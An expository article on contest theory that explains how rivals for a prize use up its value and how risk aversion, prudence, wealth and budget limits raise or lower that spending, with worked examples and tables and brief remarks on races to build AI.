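# Budget limits and risk aversion as brakes on spending in contests and AI races

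## How contests use up the value of a prize, 1967 to 1987

In economics, a contest is a competition in which all contestants spend resources trying to win, but only the winner gets the prize. Lobbying for a licence, running for office and racing to patent an invention are all contests, and many accounts describe the race to build advanced AI the same way. Contest theory is the branch of economics that studies how much the rivals spend. It grew out of a question about waste: what stops many rivals for one prize from spending, in total, as much as the prize is worth?

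Suppose a town invites architects to submit designs for a new library. The commission is worth $120,000 to the winner before the cost of entering, and this is the prize, V. Each firm pays for its own drawings and models, and the losers get nothing back. The number of firms is n, one firm's spending is x, and the total spending of all the firms is X. The dissipation rate is X divided by V. If two firms spend $30,000 each, the rate is 0.5 and dissipation is partial. At a rate of 1, dissipation is full, and the firms as a group gain nothing because their total spending equals the prize.

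### Full dissipation as an assumption

In a 1967 paper on the welfare costs of tariffs, monopoly and theft, the economist Gordon Tullock argued that firms use up resources to gain and defend a monopolist's extra profit (Hillman and Long, 2017, *Rent Seeking*). Textbooks had treated that profit as a mere transfer from customers to owners. Theft is a clear example of the loss, because thieves put time and tools into planning before anyone knows which of them will succeed, and society loses that effort whoever ends up with the money.

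Tullock's argument left open how large the loss is. The legal scholar Richard Posner argued that it equals the value of the prize. Posner (1974), *The Social Costs of Monopoly and Regulation*, a working paper that the *Journal of Political Economy* published in 1975, assumes that competition to become a monopolist reduces the expected profit from trying to zero, and that the resources firms use in trying do not become more expensive as firms use more of them. In Posner's example, ten firms have equal chances at a monopoly worth $1 million. If they are indifferent to risk, each spends $100,000, for a total of $1 million. Nine of them lose their money, and the tenth makes a windfall. This would explain why the costs are hard to see, since most of them lie in failed lobbying campaigns and applications.

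Assuming full dissipation makes it possible to estimate total spending from the value of the prize, without observing the spending itself. Arnold Harberger had estimated the conventional loss from monopoly in American manufacturing at no more than 0.1 per cent of national product, and Posner's formula raises that to about 3.4 per cent (though Posner distrusted the profit data behind Harberger's estimate). Nearly all of the increase comes from counting the prize as spent, so the figure is only as reliable as the assumption of zero profit. Posner defended that assumption as standard in economics and reasonable until better evidence arrived, arguing that anyone can apply for a patent or a television licence. The argument lacks an account of how much a single firm would choose to spend, given what its rivals are spending.

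### The lottery contest

Tullock published a model of contests in "Efficient Rent-Seeking" (1980). In its simplest version, the lottery contest, a contestant's chance of winning equals its share of total spending, as if spending bought raffle tickets. Hillman and Long set out the solution, which takes only a few lines.

Write Y for what a contestant's rivals spend together. If the contestant spends x, its expected profit is

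Vx/(x + Y) − x.

One more dollar raises its expected winnings by VY/(x + Y)². The contestant goes on adding dollars until that gain has fallen to exactly one dollar:

VY/(x + Y)² = 1.

Contestants who are alike spend alike, so Y = (n − 1)x and x + Y = nx. Substituting these into the condition gives the spending of each and of all:

x = (n − 1)V/n² and X = (n − 1)V/n.

The dissipation rate is therefore (n − 1)/n. Each contestant has an expected profit of V/n², which is small when n is large but never zero.

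| Contestants (n) | Spending of each, library example | Total spending, library example | Dissipation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $30,000 | $60,000 | 0.50 |
| 5 | $19,200 | $96,000 | 0.80 |
| 10 | $10,800 | $108,000 | 0.90 |
| 100 | $1,188 | $118,800 | 0.99 |

Posner's answer is thus the limit of Tullock's as the number of contestants grows, but with two contestants it overstates spending by a factor of two. Posner wrote as if firms that spend until the last dollar returns one dollar must make no profit. But in a lottery contest, earlier dollars return more than the last one, because each extra ticket a contestant buys dilutes the tickets it already holds. With two contestants, each dollar spent returns two on average. With a hundred, a contestant's own tickets are such a small part of the pool that the dilution hardly matters.

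The same gap appears in Posner's example of ten firms. Under the lottery rule, each would spend $90,000 rather than $100,000. If nine of them each spent $100,000, the tenth would do best to spend only about $49,000.

Free entry can restore full dissipation. Each contestant's expected profit, V/n², is always positive, so another contestant always has a reason to join unless entry itself costs something. *Free entry and efficient rent seeking*, by Richard Higgins, William Shughart and Robert Tollison (1985), addressed Tullock's unexplained assumption that the number of bidders is fixed. According to Hillman and Samet (1987), in *Dissipation of contestable rents by small numbers of contenders*, firms in that model choose at random whether to pay an entry cost, and on average just enough enter to use up the prize. In a simpler case, if entering the library competition costs $1,200, firms join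 until expected profit has fallen to that sum, which happens at ten firms. They spend $108,000 on designs and $12,000 on entry, which together equal the $120,000 prize.

### How much a lead in spending counts

In Tullock's general version of the contest, a contestant who spends x wins with probability xʳ divided by the sum of all contestants' xʳ. The exponent r is the contest's decisiveness, meaning how strongly a lead in spending raises the chance of winning. In *From Monopoly to Competition*, Deng, Gafni and colleagues (2021) interpret r as a measure of how well the organiser can observe effort. All contestants have the same chance of winning when r = 0, whatever they spend, and the contest is a lottery contest when r = 1.

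The same derivation now gives

X = r(n − 1)V/n.

When r is below 1, total spending approaches rV as the number of contestants grows. At r = 0.5, at least half the prize's value remains however many firms enter. Hillman and Long also make the broader claim that dissipation becomes complete in the limit under any rule where a contestant's own spending helps and rivals' spending hurts, but their own formula for r below 1 contradicts this. The exception matters when explaining low spending by limited budgets or risk aversion, because a contest that rewards spending only weakly also produces low spending.

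The formula holds only up to r = n/(n − 1), which is 2 for two contestants and about 1.11 for ten. At that limit, total spending equals V and expected profit is zero. Above it, the formula fails because it implies an expected loss, which each contestant could avoid by spending nothing. With two contestants and r = 3, for example, each would spend three quarters of V, so the total would be one and a half times the prize and each would expect to lose a quarter of V.

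Tullock published numerical examples of such overspending, which caused long confusion. *The solution to the Tullock rent-seeking game when R > 2* (Baye, Kovenock and de Vries, 1994) resolved the case of two contestants. Above r = 2, the contestants choose their spending at random from a range instead of settling on one amount, and their expected total spending never exceeds the prize. If they can vary their spending by arbitrarily small steps, the expected total equals the prize. A 1989 experiment by Edward Millner and Michael Pratt, with a prize of $8, fits this result better than it fits the faulty formula. At r = 3, the subjects' total spending averaged 84 per cent of the prize, far below the 150 per cent the formula predicts. At r = 1, it averaged 56 per cent, slightly above the predicted 50. In *Efficient Rent-Seeking*, a collection of papers on the paradox, Lockard and Tullock still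 treated the matter as open, saying they believed a logical solution existed but did not know what it was.

### The all-pay auction

As r grows without bound, the contest becomes an all-pay auction, in which everyone pays and the highest spender wins for certain, however small the lead. Hillman and Samet studied this case because they doubted Posner's premise of open competition. Connections, special knowledge or incumbency often leave only a few insiders able to compete, and full dissipation would then need an explanation other than open competition.

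No fixed pair of bids can be stable here. If two firms spend the same amount, either can win outright by adding a dollar. If one spends more, the other is wasting its money and should drop to zero. The leader should then cut its spending to almost nothing, which gives the other a reason to bid again. Earlier writers had conjectured that the game had no equilibrium. Hillman and Samet showed that it has one in which each contestant chooses its spending at random, so its rivals can't predict it.

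Two equal rivals each pick an amount at random, with every figure between 0 and V equally likely. A firm that spends x then beats its rival with probability x/V. Its expected winnings are x, the same as its spending, so no amount in this range is better than any other and neither firm can gain by changing its behaviour. On average each firm spends V/2, so the two together use up the whole prize, whereas the lottery contest needs many rivals to come close to that.

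With n contestants, the probability that a given contestant spends no more than x is (x/V) raised to the power 1/(n − 1). The chance that a contestant who spends x outspends all n − 1 rivals is again x/V. Average spending per contestant is V/n, so the expected total is V for every n, and entry changes only how the spending is spread. With ten firms in the library competition, the average is $12,000, but a given firm spends less than about $235 half of the time. The expected total is still V if some firms stay out, because at least two remain active and together they spend V on average.

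The result is about average total spending. In a single contest between two rivals, the total exceeds V half of the time. *The incidence of overdissipation in rent seeking contests* therefore argues that Tullock's analysis of overspending was flawed, but that rational contestants do sometimes spend more together than the prize is worth.

Two changes to the set-up reduce total spending even here. If the town requires every entrant to spend at least $30,000, for example, two firms spend a combined $112,500 on average, and the total falls towards $90,000 as the number of firms grows. Hillman and Samet still count this as complete dissipation, because expected spending equals the value of the prize multiplied by the chance that someone enters and wins it. Measured against V, however, dissipation is partial and falls as rivals are added. Unequal stakes have a larger effect. If the commission is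 worth $120,000 to one firm and $60,000 to the other, the formulas in Hillman and Long give an expected total of $45,000 in the all-pay auction and $40,000 in the lottery contest. In the auction, the stronger firm has no reason to bid more than the prize is worth to the weaker one, and the weaker one often stays out.

### What the results take for granted

Hillman and Long note that Tullock came to think full dissipation was unlikely in practice, because observed lobbying looked small compared with the favours at stake. He attributed this to politics, since democratic governments have to hand out favours in roundabout ways and members of interest groups leave the lobbying to one another. Neither explanation involves the lobbyists' budgets or their attitude to risk.

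The models assume away both risk aversion and budget limits. In all the calculations above, contestants are indifferent to risk, meaning they care only about the average outcome. Hillman and Samet list this among the conditions behind the traditional claim of full dissipation, together with constant returns to spending and no advantage for incumbents. The models also assume that contestants can afford whatever they wish to spend, an assumption so natural that the list leaves it out.

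A contestant's budget, B, is the most it can spend. The budget binds when the contestant would otherwise spend more. In the two-firm lottery contest, where each firm wants to spend $30,000, a budget of $20,000 binds but one of $50,000 does not. In the all-pay auction, a firm must sometimes be ready to spend nearly the full $120,000, so any budget below that amount binds.

Risk aversion means preferring a sure sum to a gamble with the same average. Economists model it with a utility function u that flattens as wealth w rises, so an extra dollar adds less to a rich contestant's well-being than to a poor one's. A firm in the two-firm lottery contest ends up either $90,000 ahead or $30,000 behind, for an average gain of $30,000. A risk-averse firm would give up that gamble for less than $30,000 in cash. Full dissipation is especially sensitive to risk aversion, because it leaves an average gain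 of zero and so no reward for bearing the risk. Hillman and Samet proved that risk-averse contestants in their auction spend less than V in total, however many take part.

Both limits matter more when rivals spend year after year, as in an arms race or a race to develop a technology. Racing intensity is the total that rivals spend in a period on getting ahead of one another. In the models above it equals X, because a contestant without rivals would win the prize by spending almost nothing. A real company would still pay for research if it had no rivals, so its research spending overstates what it spends on racing.

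## Risk aversion and the ceiling on spending with many contestants, from 1984

Risk-averse contestants turn down a gamble that returns nothing on average, so their total spending must be less than the prize is worth. Hillman and Katz (1984) were the first to ask how much less, in *Risk-Averse Rent Seekers and the Social Cost of Monopoly Power*. They worked mainly with Posner's account of open competition and left strategic behaviour to an appendix. According to Kahana and Klunover, in *Rent seeking and the excess burden of taxation*, the 1984 model assumes constant relative risk aversion, meaning that rich and poor contestants would give up the same share of their wealth to avoid a gamble over a given share of it. Spending falls as this aversion rises.

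Posner's ten firms, with equal chances at a monopoly worth $1 million, show the effect. Suppose each firm has a single owner who has $1 million and logarithmic utility, u = ln w, under which an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich. In millions of dollars, an owner who stakes x neither gains nor loses by entering when

(1/10) ln(2 − x) + (9/10) ln(1 − x) = ln 1 = 0.

The solution is a stake of about $70,400 per firm, so the ten firms spend about $704,000 instead of Posner's $1 million. Each owner makes an average profit of almost $30,000, just enough to make up for the risk.

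For small prizes, Hillman and Katz derived a formula from a Taylor expansion, which approximates a curve from its slope and curvature at one point. Cornes and Hartley (2008), in *Risk aversion in symmetric and asymmetric contests*, give an equivalent expression, which is roughly

X/V ≈ 1 + V·u″(w)/2u′(w) + V²·u‴(w)/6u′(w).

The first correction is half the prize times −u″/u′, the coefficient of absolute risk aversion. With logarithmic utility and a prize of one tenth of wealth, the formula gives 0.953, which is correct to three decimals. It gives 0.83 instead of the correct 0.69 when the prize equals wealth, and an absurd 29 when the prize is ten times wealth. Hillman and Katz therefore used numerical methods for larger prizes. Cornes and Hartley found an exact formula for the limit with many contestants and report that it matches Hillman and Katz's numerical results.

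### The limit in the lottery contest

Take n identical contestants with wealth w and utility u, and again write Y for the spending of one contestant's rivals. A contestant who spends x has expected utility

[x/(x + Y)]·u(w + V − x) + [Y/(x + Y)]·u(w − x).

One more dollar raises the chance of winning by Y/(x + Y)². The value of that is the gap between the utility of winning and the utility of losing. The contestant pays the dollar in either case, so its cost is an average of the marginal utilities in the two outcomes. Spending stops where gain and cost are equal:

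[Y/(x + Y)²]·[u(w + V − x) − u(w − x)] = [x/(x + Y)]·u′(w + V − x) + [Y/(x + Y)]·u′(w − x).

Substituting Y = (n − 1)x and X = nx, as before, and solving for the total gives

X = (n − 1)·[u(w + V − x) − u(w − x)] / [u′(w + V − x) + (n − 1)·u′(w − x)].

Under risk neutrality u′ is constant, and this reduces to the earlier result, (n − 1)V/n. Under risk aversion u flattens, so the utility gap is at most V·u′(w − x) and X can't exceed V. Each contestant's spending, X/n, must then shrink towards zero as n grows. The winner's marginal utility also drops out of the denominator, because it counts once against n − 1 times for the loser's. What remains is

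X → [u(w + V) − u(w)]/u′(w).

The numerator adds up what each dollar of the prize is worth to the winner. Each dollar goes to someone already richer than w, so it is worth less than u′(w), and the total is less than V. Dividing the total by V gives the limiting dissipation rate, which is the average worth of a prize dollar relative to a dollar the contestant already has.

The shortfall arises because the last $60,000 of the prize would be worth less to the firms' owners than the first. Fear of losing the stake has no effect in the limit, as the number of contestants grows. If a thousand firms enter the library competition and each owner has $120,000 and logarithmic utility, each stakes about $83. Losing $83 hurts such an owner almost exactly 83 times as much as losing one dollar. The extra hurt from risk aversion shrinks with the square of the stake, so it vanishes in the limit even when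 added up over all the contestants.

This reasoning assumes a smooth utility function. Under loss aversion, a dollar lost counts for more than a dollar gained, however small the sum. *Loss Aversion and the Tullock Paradox* (Cornes and Hartley, 2003) shows that this also cuts spending significantly. If a lost dollar counts double and utility is otherwise linear, the same derivation gives a limit of V/2 for a prize of any size, so the stake matters but wealth does not.

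The reasoning also requires the number of prizes to stay fixed. Azrieli and Chambers (2024) study very large contests that reward a fixed fraction of contestants in *Success functions in large contests*. In these contests, each contestant keeps a real chance of winning and makes a sizeable effort however many take part.

As the number of contestants grows without limit, the total of the sure sums they would accept in place of their gambles approaches zero, so the burden of risk offsets whatever part of the prize they leave unspent. In the library example with a thousand firms, spending takes about $83,000 and the burden of risk about $37,000. Allard (1999), in *Risk Aversion and the Full Costs of Rent-Seeking*, criticises earlier analyses for counting what contestants spend but ignoring this burden. This is a good objection to using the formula to measure Posner's social loss, but the formula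 still measures how much rivals spend.

### How much lower spending is

With logarithmic utility the limiting rate is ln(1 + V/w) divided by V/w. More generally, constant relative risk aversion comes with a coefficient, equal to w times −u″/u′, which is 1 for logarithmic utility and higher for more cautious people. The formula gives these limiting dissipation rates:

| Prize relative to wealth | Coefficient 0.5 | Coefficient 1 (logarithmic) | Coefficient 2 | Coefficient 4 |
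|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.03 |

When the prize V is small compared with each contestant's wealth w, even quite cautious contestants together spend most of its value. Fabella (1992), in *A note on the Tullock dissipation rate*, shows that the share of the prize spent approaches the risk-neutral share as the prize shrinks. When the prize is large, risk aversion can reduce spending severely. With a risk-aversion coefficient of 2, total spending approaches wV/(w + V) as the number of contestants grows, so a very large field spends less in total than any one contestant owns, however valuable the prize. With logarithmic utility, total spending has no such bound, but raising the prize from 10 to 100 times wealth only increases it from 2.4w to 4.6w.

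The other standard case is constant absolute risk aversion, u = −e^(−aw), in which a contestant would pay the same to avoid a given gamble whether rich or poor. Wealth then cancels out of the first-order condition, which gives an exact total for any number of contestants:

X/V = (n − 1)(1 − e^(−aV)) / [aV(n − 1 + e^(−aV))].

As n grows, this approaches (1 − e^(−aV))/aV. For a sense of scale, a firm with aV = 2 would trade an even chance of the $120,000 library commission for about $34,000 in cash.

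| Contestants (n) | Risk-neutral | Logarithmic utility, prize equal to wealth | Constant absolute risk aversion, aV = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.43 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.43 |
| Limit | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.43 |

Risk aversion matters much more in a crowded contest than between two rivals. At aV = 2 it cuts spending by about a quarter when there are two contestants and by more than half in the limit. With two, each contestant has an even chance of paying its last dollar as the winner, when a dollar means less to it, and this makes spending cheaper. In a crowd it almost certainly pays as a loser. Fabella found a case in which the two effects cancel exactly: with quadratic utility, two risk-averse contestants spend as much as two risk-neutral ones, whatever the size of the prize. (With other utility functions risk aversion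 can even raise spending in small contests.)

The limit is a true ceiling only if each new entrant raises the total. Cornes and Hartley prove in the 2008 paper that this holds for a class of contestants they call regular. The class includes everyone with constant absolute risk aversion, and people with logarithmic utility if the prize is at most half their wealth. Cornes and Hartley conjecture that it is enough for absolute risk aversion not to increase with wealth. With contestants outside the class, total spending can exceed the limit. In one example from the paper, ten contestants with the utility function c − 0.45c², where c is the gain or loss, compete for a prize of 1. In the equilibrium where all ten spend the same amount, they spend 0.563 in total, slightly more than the limit of 0.55. The same contest has other equilibria, in which three contestants spend 0.184 each and seven stay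 out.

### Other rules for winning

The ceiling also depends on decisiveness r, which measures how strongly spending affects the odds. When r is below 1, the total spending of risk-neutral contestants approaches rV as their number grows. Cornes and Hartley (2000), in *Rentseeking by Players with Constant Absolute Risk Aversion*, show that risk aversion reduces this limit by the same factor as before. At r = 0.5 and aV = 2, total spending therefore approaches half of 0.43, or about 0.22, of V.

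The factor r arises because, under Tullock's formula with r below 1, the effect of an extra dollar on a contestant's weight grows without limit as the contestant's spending approaches zero. Cornes and Hartley (2001), in *Asymmetric Contests with General Technologies*, show that if this effect is bounded, total spending in large contests approaches the value of the prize even when returns diminish. With many contestants, each spends so little that only the returns to the first few dollars matter. For example, if a contestant that spends x has a weight of √(1 + x) − 1 instead of √x, risk-neutral contestants again spend the full value of the prize in the limit.

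The ceiling is higher in the all-pay auction than in the lottery contest. For aV = 2, Hillman and Samet's model gives expected total spending of 0.69V with two contestants and 0.61V in the limit of many contestants, compared with 0.43V in the lottery contest. The firms that spend most usually win the auction, so they pay for much of their spending out of the prize, whereas losers do nearly all the spending in a large lottery contest.

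### Contestants who differ

All these results assume identical contestants. When contestants differ in risk aversion, total spending in a large lottery contest reflects the attitudes of the least risk-averse rather than the average. Cornes and Hartley (2003), in *Risk Aversion, Heterogeneity and Contests*, prove that a contest among people with constant but different degrees of absolute risk aversion has exactly one equilibrium. Of two otherwise identical contestants, the less risk-averse one spends more, and in a large contest the more risk-averse may drop out.

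If the others spend X in total, a newcomer's first dollar buys a chance of about 1/X at the prize. That chance adds [u(w + V) − u(w)]/X in utility, while spending the dollar reduces utility by u′(w). The newcomer therefore stays out once X reaches [u(w + V) − u(w)]/u′(w), which is the same expression as the ceiling for many contestants like it.

Suppose ten cautious firms with aV = 2 compete for the library commission. They spend about $51,000 in total, and adding more firms like them would never bring the total above $51,900. Then two bolder firms with aV = 0.5 enter. These two alone would spend about $58,800, more than the level at which the cautious firms give up, so all ten withdraw. If more of the bolder firms enter, the total rises towards $94,400, or 79 per cent of the prize.

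The 2000 working paper concludes that total spending approaches the full value of the prize as the number of contestants grows, even if every contestant is risk-averse, provided the field includes people whose risk aversion is arbitrarily close to zero. When contestants are drawn at random from a population, the limit depends on the lowest degree of risk aversion in that population, however rare it is.

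A large field is not always enough, though, because it must include many contestants with little or no risk aversion. Two risk-neutral firms together spend half the prize. If every other firm has aV above about 1.6, none of them joins, and spending stays at half the prize however many there are. The argument also fails under Tullock's formula with r below 1, where a small enough stake is always worth making, so risk-averse firms stay in and hold down the total. With r = 0.5 and equal numbers of risk-neutral firms and firms with aV = 2, spending tends to 41 per cent of the prize, against 50 per cent if all were risk-neutral.

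### Whose wealth counts

The 2008 paper extends the result to other utility functions and to differences in wealth. If all the architects have logarithmic utility, but some have $12,000 and others $1.2 million, the poorer ones stay out once total spending reaches about $28,800. Two of the richer architects spend just under $60,000 between them, so the poorer ones never enter. As more rich architects join, the total approaches $114,400. With the same utility function, the ceiling can be low or high, depending on how large the prize is relative to the wealth of those who remain in the contest.

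When a firm has several owners, the relevant wealth is theirs. Suppose that many identical firms compete for the library commission and that the owners of each firm split its costs and any winnings equally. Each owner has $12,000 and logarithmic utility. With one owner per firm, the prize is ten times the owner's wealth, and the firms together spend at most 24 per cent of the prize. With ten owners per firm, each owner's share of the prize equals his or her wealth, and the ceiling rises to 69 per cent. With a hundred it is 95 per cent, although no owner is richer or less cautious than before. An AI company that spreads its risk over many investors can likewise spend more freely than its founders could with their own money.

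## When risk aversion raises spending, from 1991

Risk aversion can also lead a contestant to spend more. A contestant that spends more has more to lose, but it is also less likely to lose, much as a better lock makes a burglary less likely. Risk aversion always reduces spending in very large lottery contests, but Edward Millner and Michael Pratt pointed out in 1991 that it need not do so between two equal rivals.

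### Prudence

In the library competition, a firm ends up $120,000 better off if it wins than if it loses, however much it has spent. Spending another dollar lowers its profit by a dollar in either case and raises its chance of winning. This increases risk for an outsider and reduces it for a favourite, because the standard deviation of profit is highest when the chance of winning is one in two. It is $60,000 at that point, and $36,000 when the chance is one in ten or nine in ten.

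When two rivals are equally matched, the standard deviation of the outcome is at its peak, so a slight change in the odds barely affects it. Extra spending then makes a loss less likely but larger, and prudent contestants dislike that trade-off. Prudence means that marginal utility falls with wealth at a slowing rate, so the third derivative of the utility function u is positive. The term comes from the study of saving, because prudent people save more when their future income becomes riskier.

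The exact condition follows from the formula for total spending in the lottery contest, which Jindapon and Whaley (2015), in *Risk lovers and the rent over-investment puzzle*, arrange in a helpful way:

X = [(n − 1)V/n] · M/A.

The part in square brackets is what risk-neutral contestants would spend. M is the mean of marginal utility over all the wealth levels between losing and winning,

M = [u(w + V − x) − u(w − x)]/V,

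and A is the average of marginal utility across the two outcomes themselves, weighted by their chances,

A = (1/n)·u′(w + V − x) + [(n − 1)/n]·u′(w − x).

M is what an average dollar of the prize is worth to the contestant, and A is what a dollar of spending costs the contestant. Risk aversion lowers spending when A is larger than M and raises it when A is smaller.

With two contestants, A lies halfway between the marginal utilities of the winner and the loser. Under quadratic utility, marginal utility is a straight line, so its mean over the interval is also halfway between the ends and spending stays at the risk-neutral level, which is the exact cancellation Fabella found. Under prudence, the marginal utility curve lies below the straight line between its ends, so M is below A. For example, if the owner of each firm has $120,000 and logarithmic utility, marginal utility in equilibrium is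 1.29 times its value at $120,000 for the loser and 0.56 times that value for the winner. These average 0.93, but the mean over the interval is only 0.83, so each firm spends about $26,800 instead of $30,000. Under imprudence, marginal utility falls at an increasing rate, so the curve lies above the line and both firms spend more than $30,000.

Cornes and Hartley credit Millner and Pratt with the result that prudence lowers the spending of two risk-averse rivals, and note that Nicolas Treich extended it to larger fields of equal contestants in a 2010 paper. With more than two contestants, prudence is sufficient to lower spending but no longer necessary. The loser's marginal utility then has a weight of (n − 1)/n in A, which increases the utility lost by spending for anyone who is risk-averse, prudent or not. The next table shows total spending as a share of the prize for four kinds of contestant.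 The imprudent ones have marginal utility 1 − 0.2(1 + c)², where c is the gain or loss as a fraction of V. The quadratic column uses the function from Cornes and Hartley's example with ten contestants, and the logarithmic column again sets the prize equal to wealth.

| Contestants (n) | Risk-neutral | Risk-averse, imprudent | Risk-averse, quadratic | Risk-averse, prudent (logarithmic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
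| 2 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.65 |

Two of the imprudent contestants together spend more than two risk-neutral contestants would, but adding a third brings total spending below the risk-neutral level. Other imprudent utility functions can keep spending above that level with somewhat more contestants. But the total spending of risk-averse contestants can't exceed V, so risk aversion can add at most V/n to the risk-neutral total. That is half the prize with two contestants and a tenth with ten. The maximum increase approaches zero as the number of contestants grows, and in the limit the prudence condition no longer applies.

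Imprudence is also an awkward assumption. Menegatti (2020), in *Risk aversion in two-period rent-seeking games*, notes that a person can be both imprudent and risk-averse only over a bounded range of wealth, because marginal utility that falls ever faster must eventually turn negative. Logarithmic utility and the other standard forms, constant relative and constant absolute risk aversion, are all prudent. So among equal contestants, risk aversion raises spending only when there are few of them and their preferences are unusual.

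### Favourites and protected losers

Risk aversion has more room to raise spending when contestants are unequal. Skaperdas and Gan (1995), in *Risk Aversion in Contests*, asked whether more risk-averse contestants could have a better chance of winning than less risk-averse ones, and found no single answer for ordinary contests. Under constant absolute risk aversion, the less risk-averse contestant has the advantage. If one architect is risk-neutral and the other has aV = 2, the risk-neutral firm spends about $28,700 and the risk-averse firm about $18,900. The risk-neutral firm spends less than $30,000 because it faces a weaker opponent. With the imprudent utility function from the table, the risk-averse firm spends more, at $31,900 against just under $30,000 for its risk-neutral rival. *Risk Aversion and Prudence in Contests* (2017) finds a range of two-player contests in which greater risk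 aversion is a disadvantage if the more risk-averse player is also comparatively prudent.

Risk aversion may also lead prudent contestants to spend more if they are favourites. Suppose the town trusts an established firm so much that each of its dollars counts double. If both firms are risk-neutral, each spends about $26,700 and the established firm wins two times in three. If the established firm's owner instead has constant absolute risk aversion with aV = 1, while the rival stays risk-neutral, the firm raises its spending to $28,700, the rival cuts back to $25,600, and the total rises from $53,300 to $54,300. Extra spending reduces a favourite's risk, so caution gives it another reason to spend. The increase is small and depends on the rival being less cautious. If the rival is equally cautious, the total drops to about $42,000. When Cornes and Hartley extended the prudence result to unequal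 contestants, they had to exclude those whose chance of winning is too large.

Konrad and Schlesinger (1997), in *Risk Aversion in Rent-Seeking and Rent-Augmenting Games*, confirmed that risk aversion can raise or lower spending to win, but found that it always reduces spending to enlarge the prize. An architect who pays to persuade the town to build a bigger library ends up richer after a win and poorer after a loss, so the payment can only add risk. Spending to improve the odds also makes the loser poorer, but it reduces risk at the upper end by making the winner poorer too.

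Skaperdas and Gan do reach a definite answer under limited liability, which shields losers from some of their costs, as default shields a borrower. The more risk-averse contestant then always has the better chance of winning. In a simple version, the winner pays its costs out of the prize, and someone else pays the loser's costs. Two risk-neutral firms would each commit $40,000 to the library competition. If one of them instead has utility √z for a profit of z, it commits about $55,900, its risk-neutral rival commits $43,300, and the risk-averse firm wins 56 per cent of the time. The risk-averse firm commits more because it pays only if it wins, and it accepts a smaller profit in exchange for a better chance of making one. Menegatti reports that Liu and colleagues found in 2018 that risk aversion also raises spending when only the winner pays.

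Skaperdas and Gan also show that risk attitudes stop mattering when contestants divide the prize according to effort. Each contestant then knows what it will receive, so all contestants who prefer more money to less make the same choice.

### Wealth, and spending ahead of the prize

Companies usually pay for research or lobbying well before anyone wins. In Menegatti's model, contestants spend out of wealth w₀ today, and the winner receives the prize later, when each contestant has other wealth w₁. If equal contestants in a lottery contest give the future the same weight as the present, total spending is

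X = [(n − 1)V/n] · M₁/u′(w₀ − x),

where M₁ is mean marginal utility between w₁ and w₁ + V. The average A has gone from the formula because everyone pays before the outcome is known, so the cost of a dollar is the same for the eventual winner as for the losers. If w₀ is no larger than w₁, that cost is higher than the value of any dollar of the prize. Risk aversion alone then reduces spending, with no need for prudence.

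The condition on wealth is essential. The following figures are for two firms competing for the $120,000 commission, whose owners have logarithmic utility. Two risk-neutral firms would spend $30,000 each.

| Wealth today (w₀) | Other wealth later (w₁) | Spending of each |
|---|---|---|
| $120,000 | $120,000 | $17,700 |
| $240,000 | $120,000 | $35,400 |
| $120,000 | $240,000 | $11,000 |

Having more money today makes spending less painful, and the prize is worth less to someone who will have more money later. Menegatti suggests that this could explain why firms often start lobbying only after they have become successful. But the model has no saving or borrowing, so an owner who is rich now and poorer later can carry money forward only by spending on the contest. The effect would be weaker if owners could save.

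In Menegatti's model, uncertainty about the size of the prize makes risk-averse contestants spend less. Uncertainty about their other future income makes prudent contestants spend more, for the same reason it would make them save more.

Schroyen and Treich (2016), in *The Power of Money*, study how wealth affects effort in single-period contests. In one of their models, an "ability contest", contestants compete by exerting effort rather than spending money. Wealth doesn't make this effort easier, but it makes a money prize less valuable to them, so richer contestants have less reason to try. When contestants both stake and win money, the effect depends on the utility function. Wealth makes no difference under constant absolute risk aversion. With logarithmic utility, if two firms compete and each owner's wealth doubles from $120,000 to $240,000, the firms' total spending rises from 45 to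 48 per cent of the prize.

### All-pay auctions

When the highest spender is certain to win, a more risk-averse contestant can outspend a less risk-averse one without being imprudent, ahead or protected from loss. Ireland (2004) shows that total spending in such a contest falls as the contestants become more risk-averse, but there may be an equilibrium in which the more risk-averse contestants spend more than the others.

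In the library competition, as before, each firm's random bids must leave its rival with nothing to gain by bidding differently. If one firm is risk-neutral and the other is risk-averse, with aV = 2, the risk-averse firm must spread its bids evenly between zero and $120,000, so it spends $60,000 on average. It will make large bids only if they come with better odds than a risk-neutral firm would require, so the risk-neutral firm must bid low more often and spends about $41,200 on average. The risk-averse firm wins about two times in three. Total spending averages about $101,200, compared with $120,000 between two risk-neutral firms.

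These calculations assume that each firm knows what the prize is worth to the other. In *All-pay auctions with risk-averse players*, Fibich, Gavious and Sela (2006) assume instead that each bidder knows only its own value. Risk aversion then makes low-value bidders spend less than they would if they were risk-neutral, and high-value bidders spend more. Suppose two firms each value the commission at somewhere between zero and $120,000, with all values equally likely, and both have constant absolute risk aversion with aV = 2 at the highest value. A firm that values the commission at $60,000 bids about $13,300, compared with $15,000 if both firms were risk-neutral. A firm that values it at $120,000 bids about $83,000, compared with $60,000. The low-value firm bids less because it will probably lose anyway, while the high-value firm is likely to win and bids more to make sure.

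### Contestants who like risk

Risk-loving contestants prefer a gamble to a sure sum equal to its average, and their utility functions grow steeper with wealth. Jindapon and Whaley show that a large enough group of them will spend more in total than the prize is worth, even in a lottery contest with a fixed number of contestants. In their examples, each contestant has wealth of 4 and the prize is worth 1. The last column below adds the limit for very large numbers of contestants, which comes from the same formula as the ceiling for risk-averse contestants.

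| Utility function | Total, n = 2 | Total, n = 3 | Total, n = 6 | Fewest contestants who overspend | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.833 | none | 1.00 |
| w^1.5 | 0.502 | 0.693 | 0.870 | 20 | 1.06 |
| w³ | 0.496 | 0.717 | 0.972 | 7 | 1.27 |
| e^(1.5w) | 0.424 | 0.717 | 1.224 | 5 | 2.32 |
| e^(3w) | 0.302 | 0.576 | 1.266 | 5 | 6.36 |

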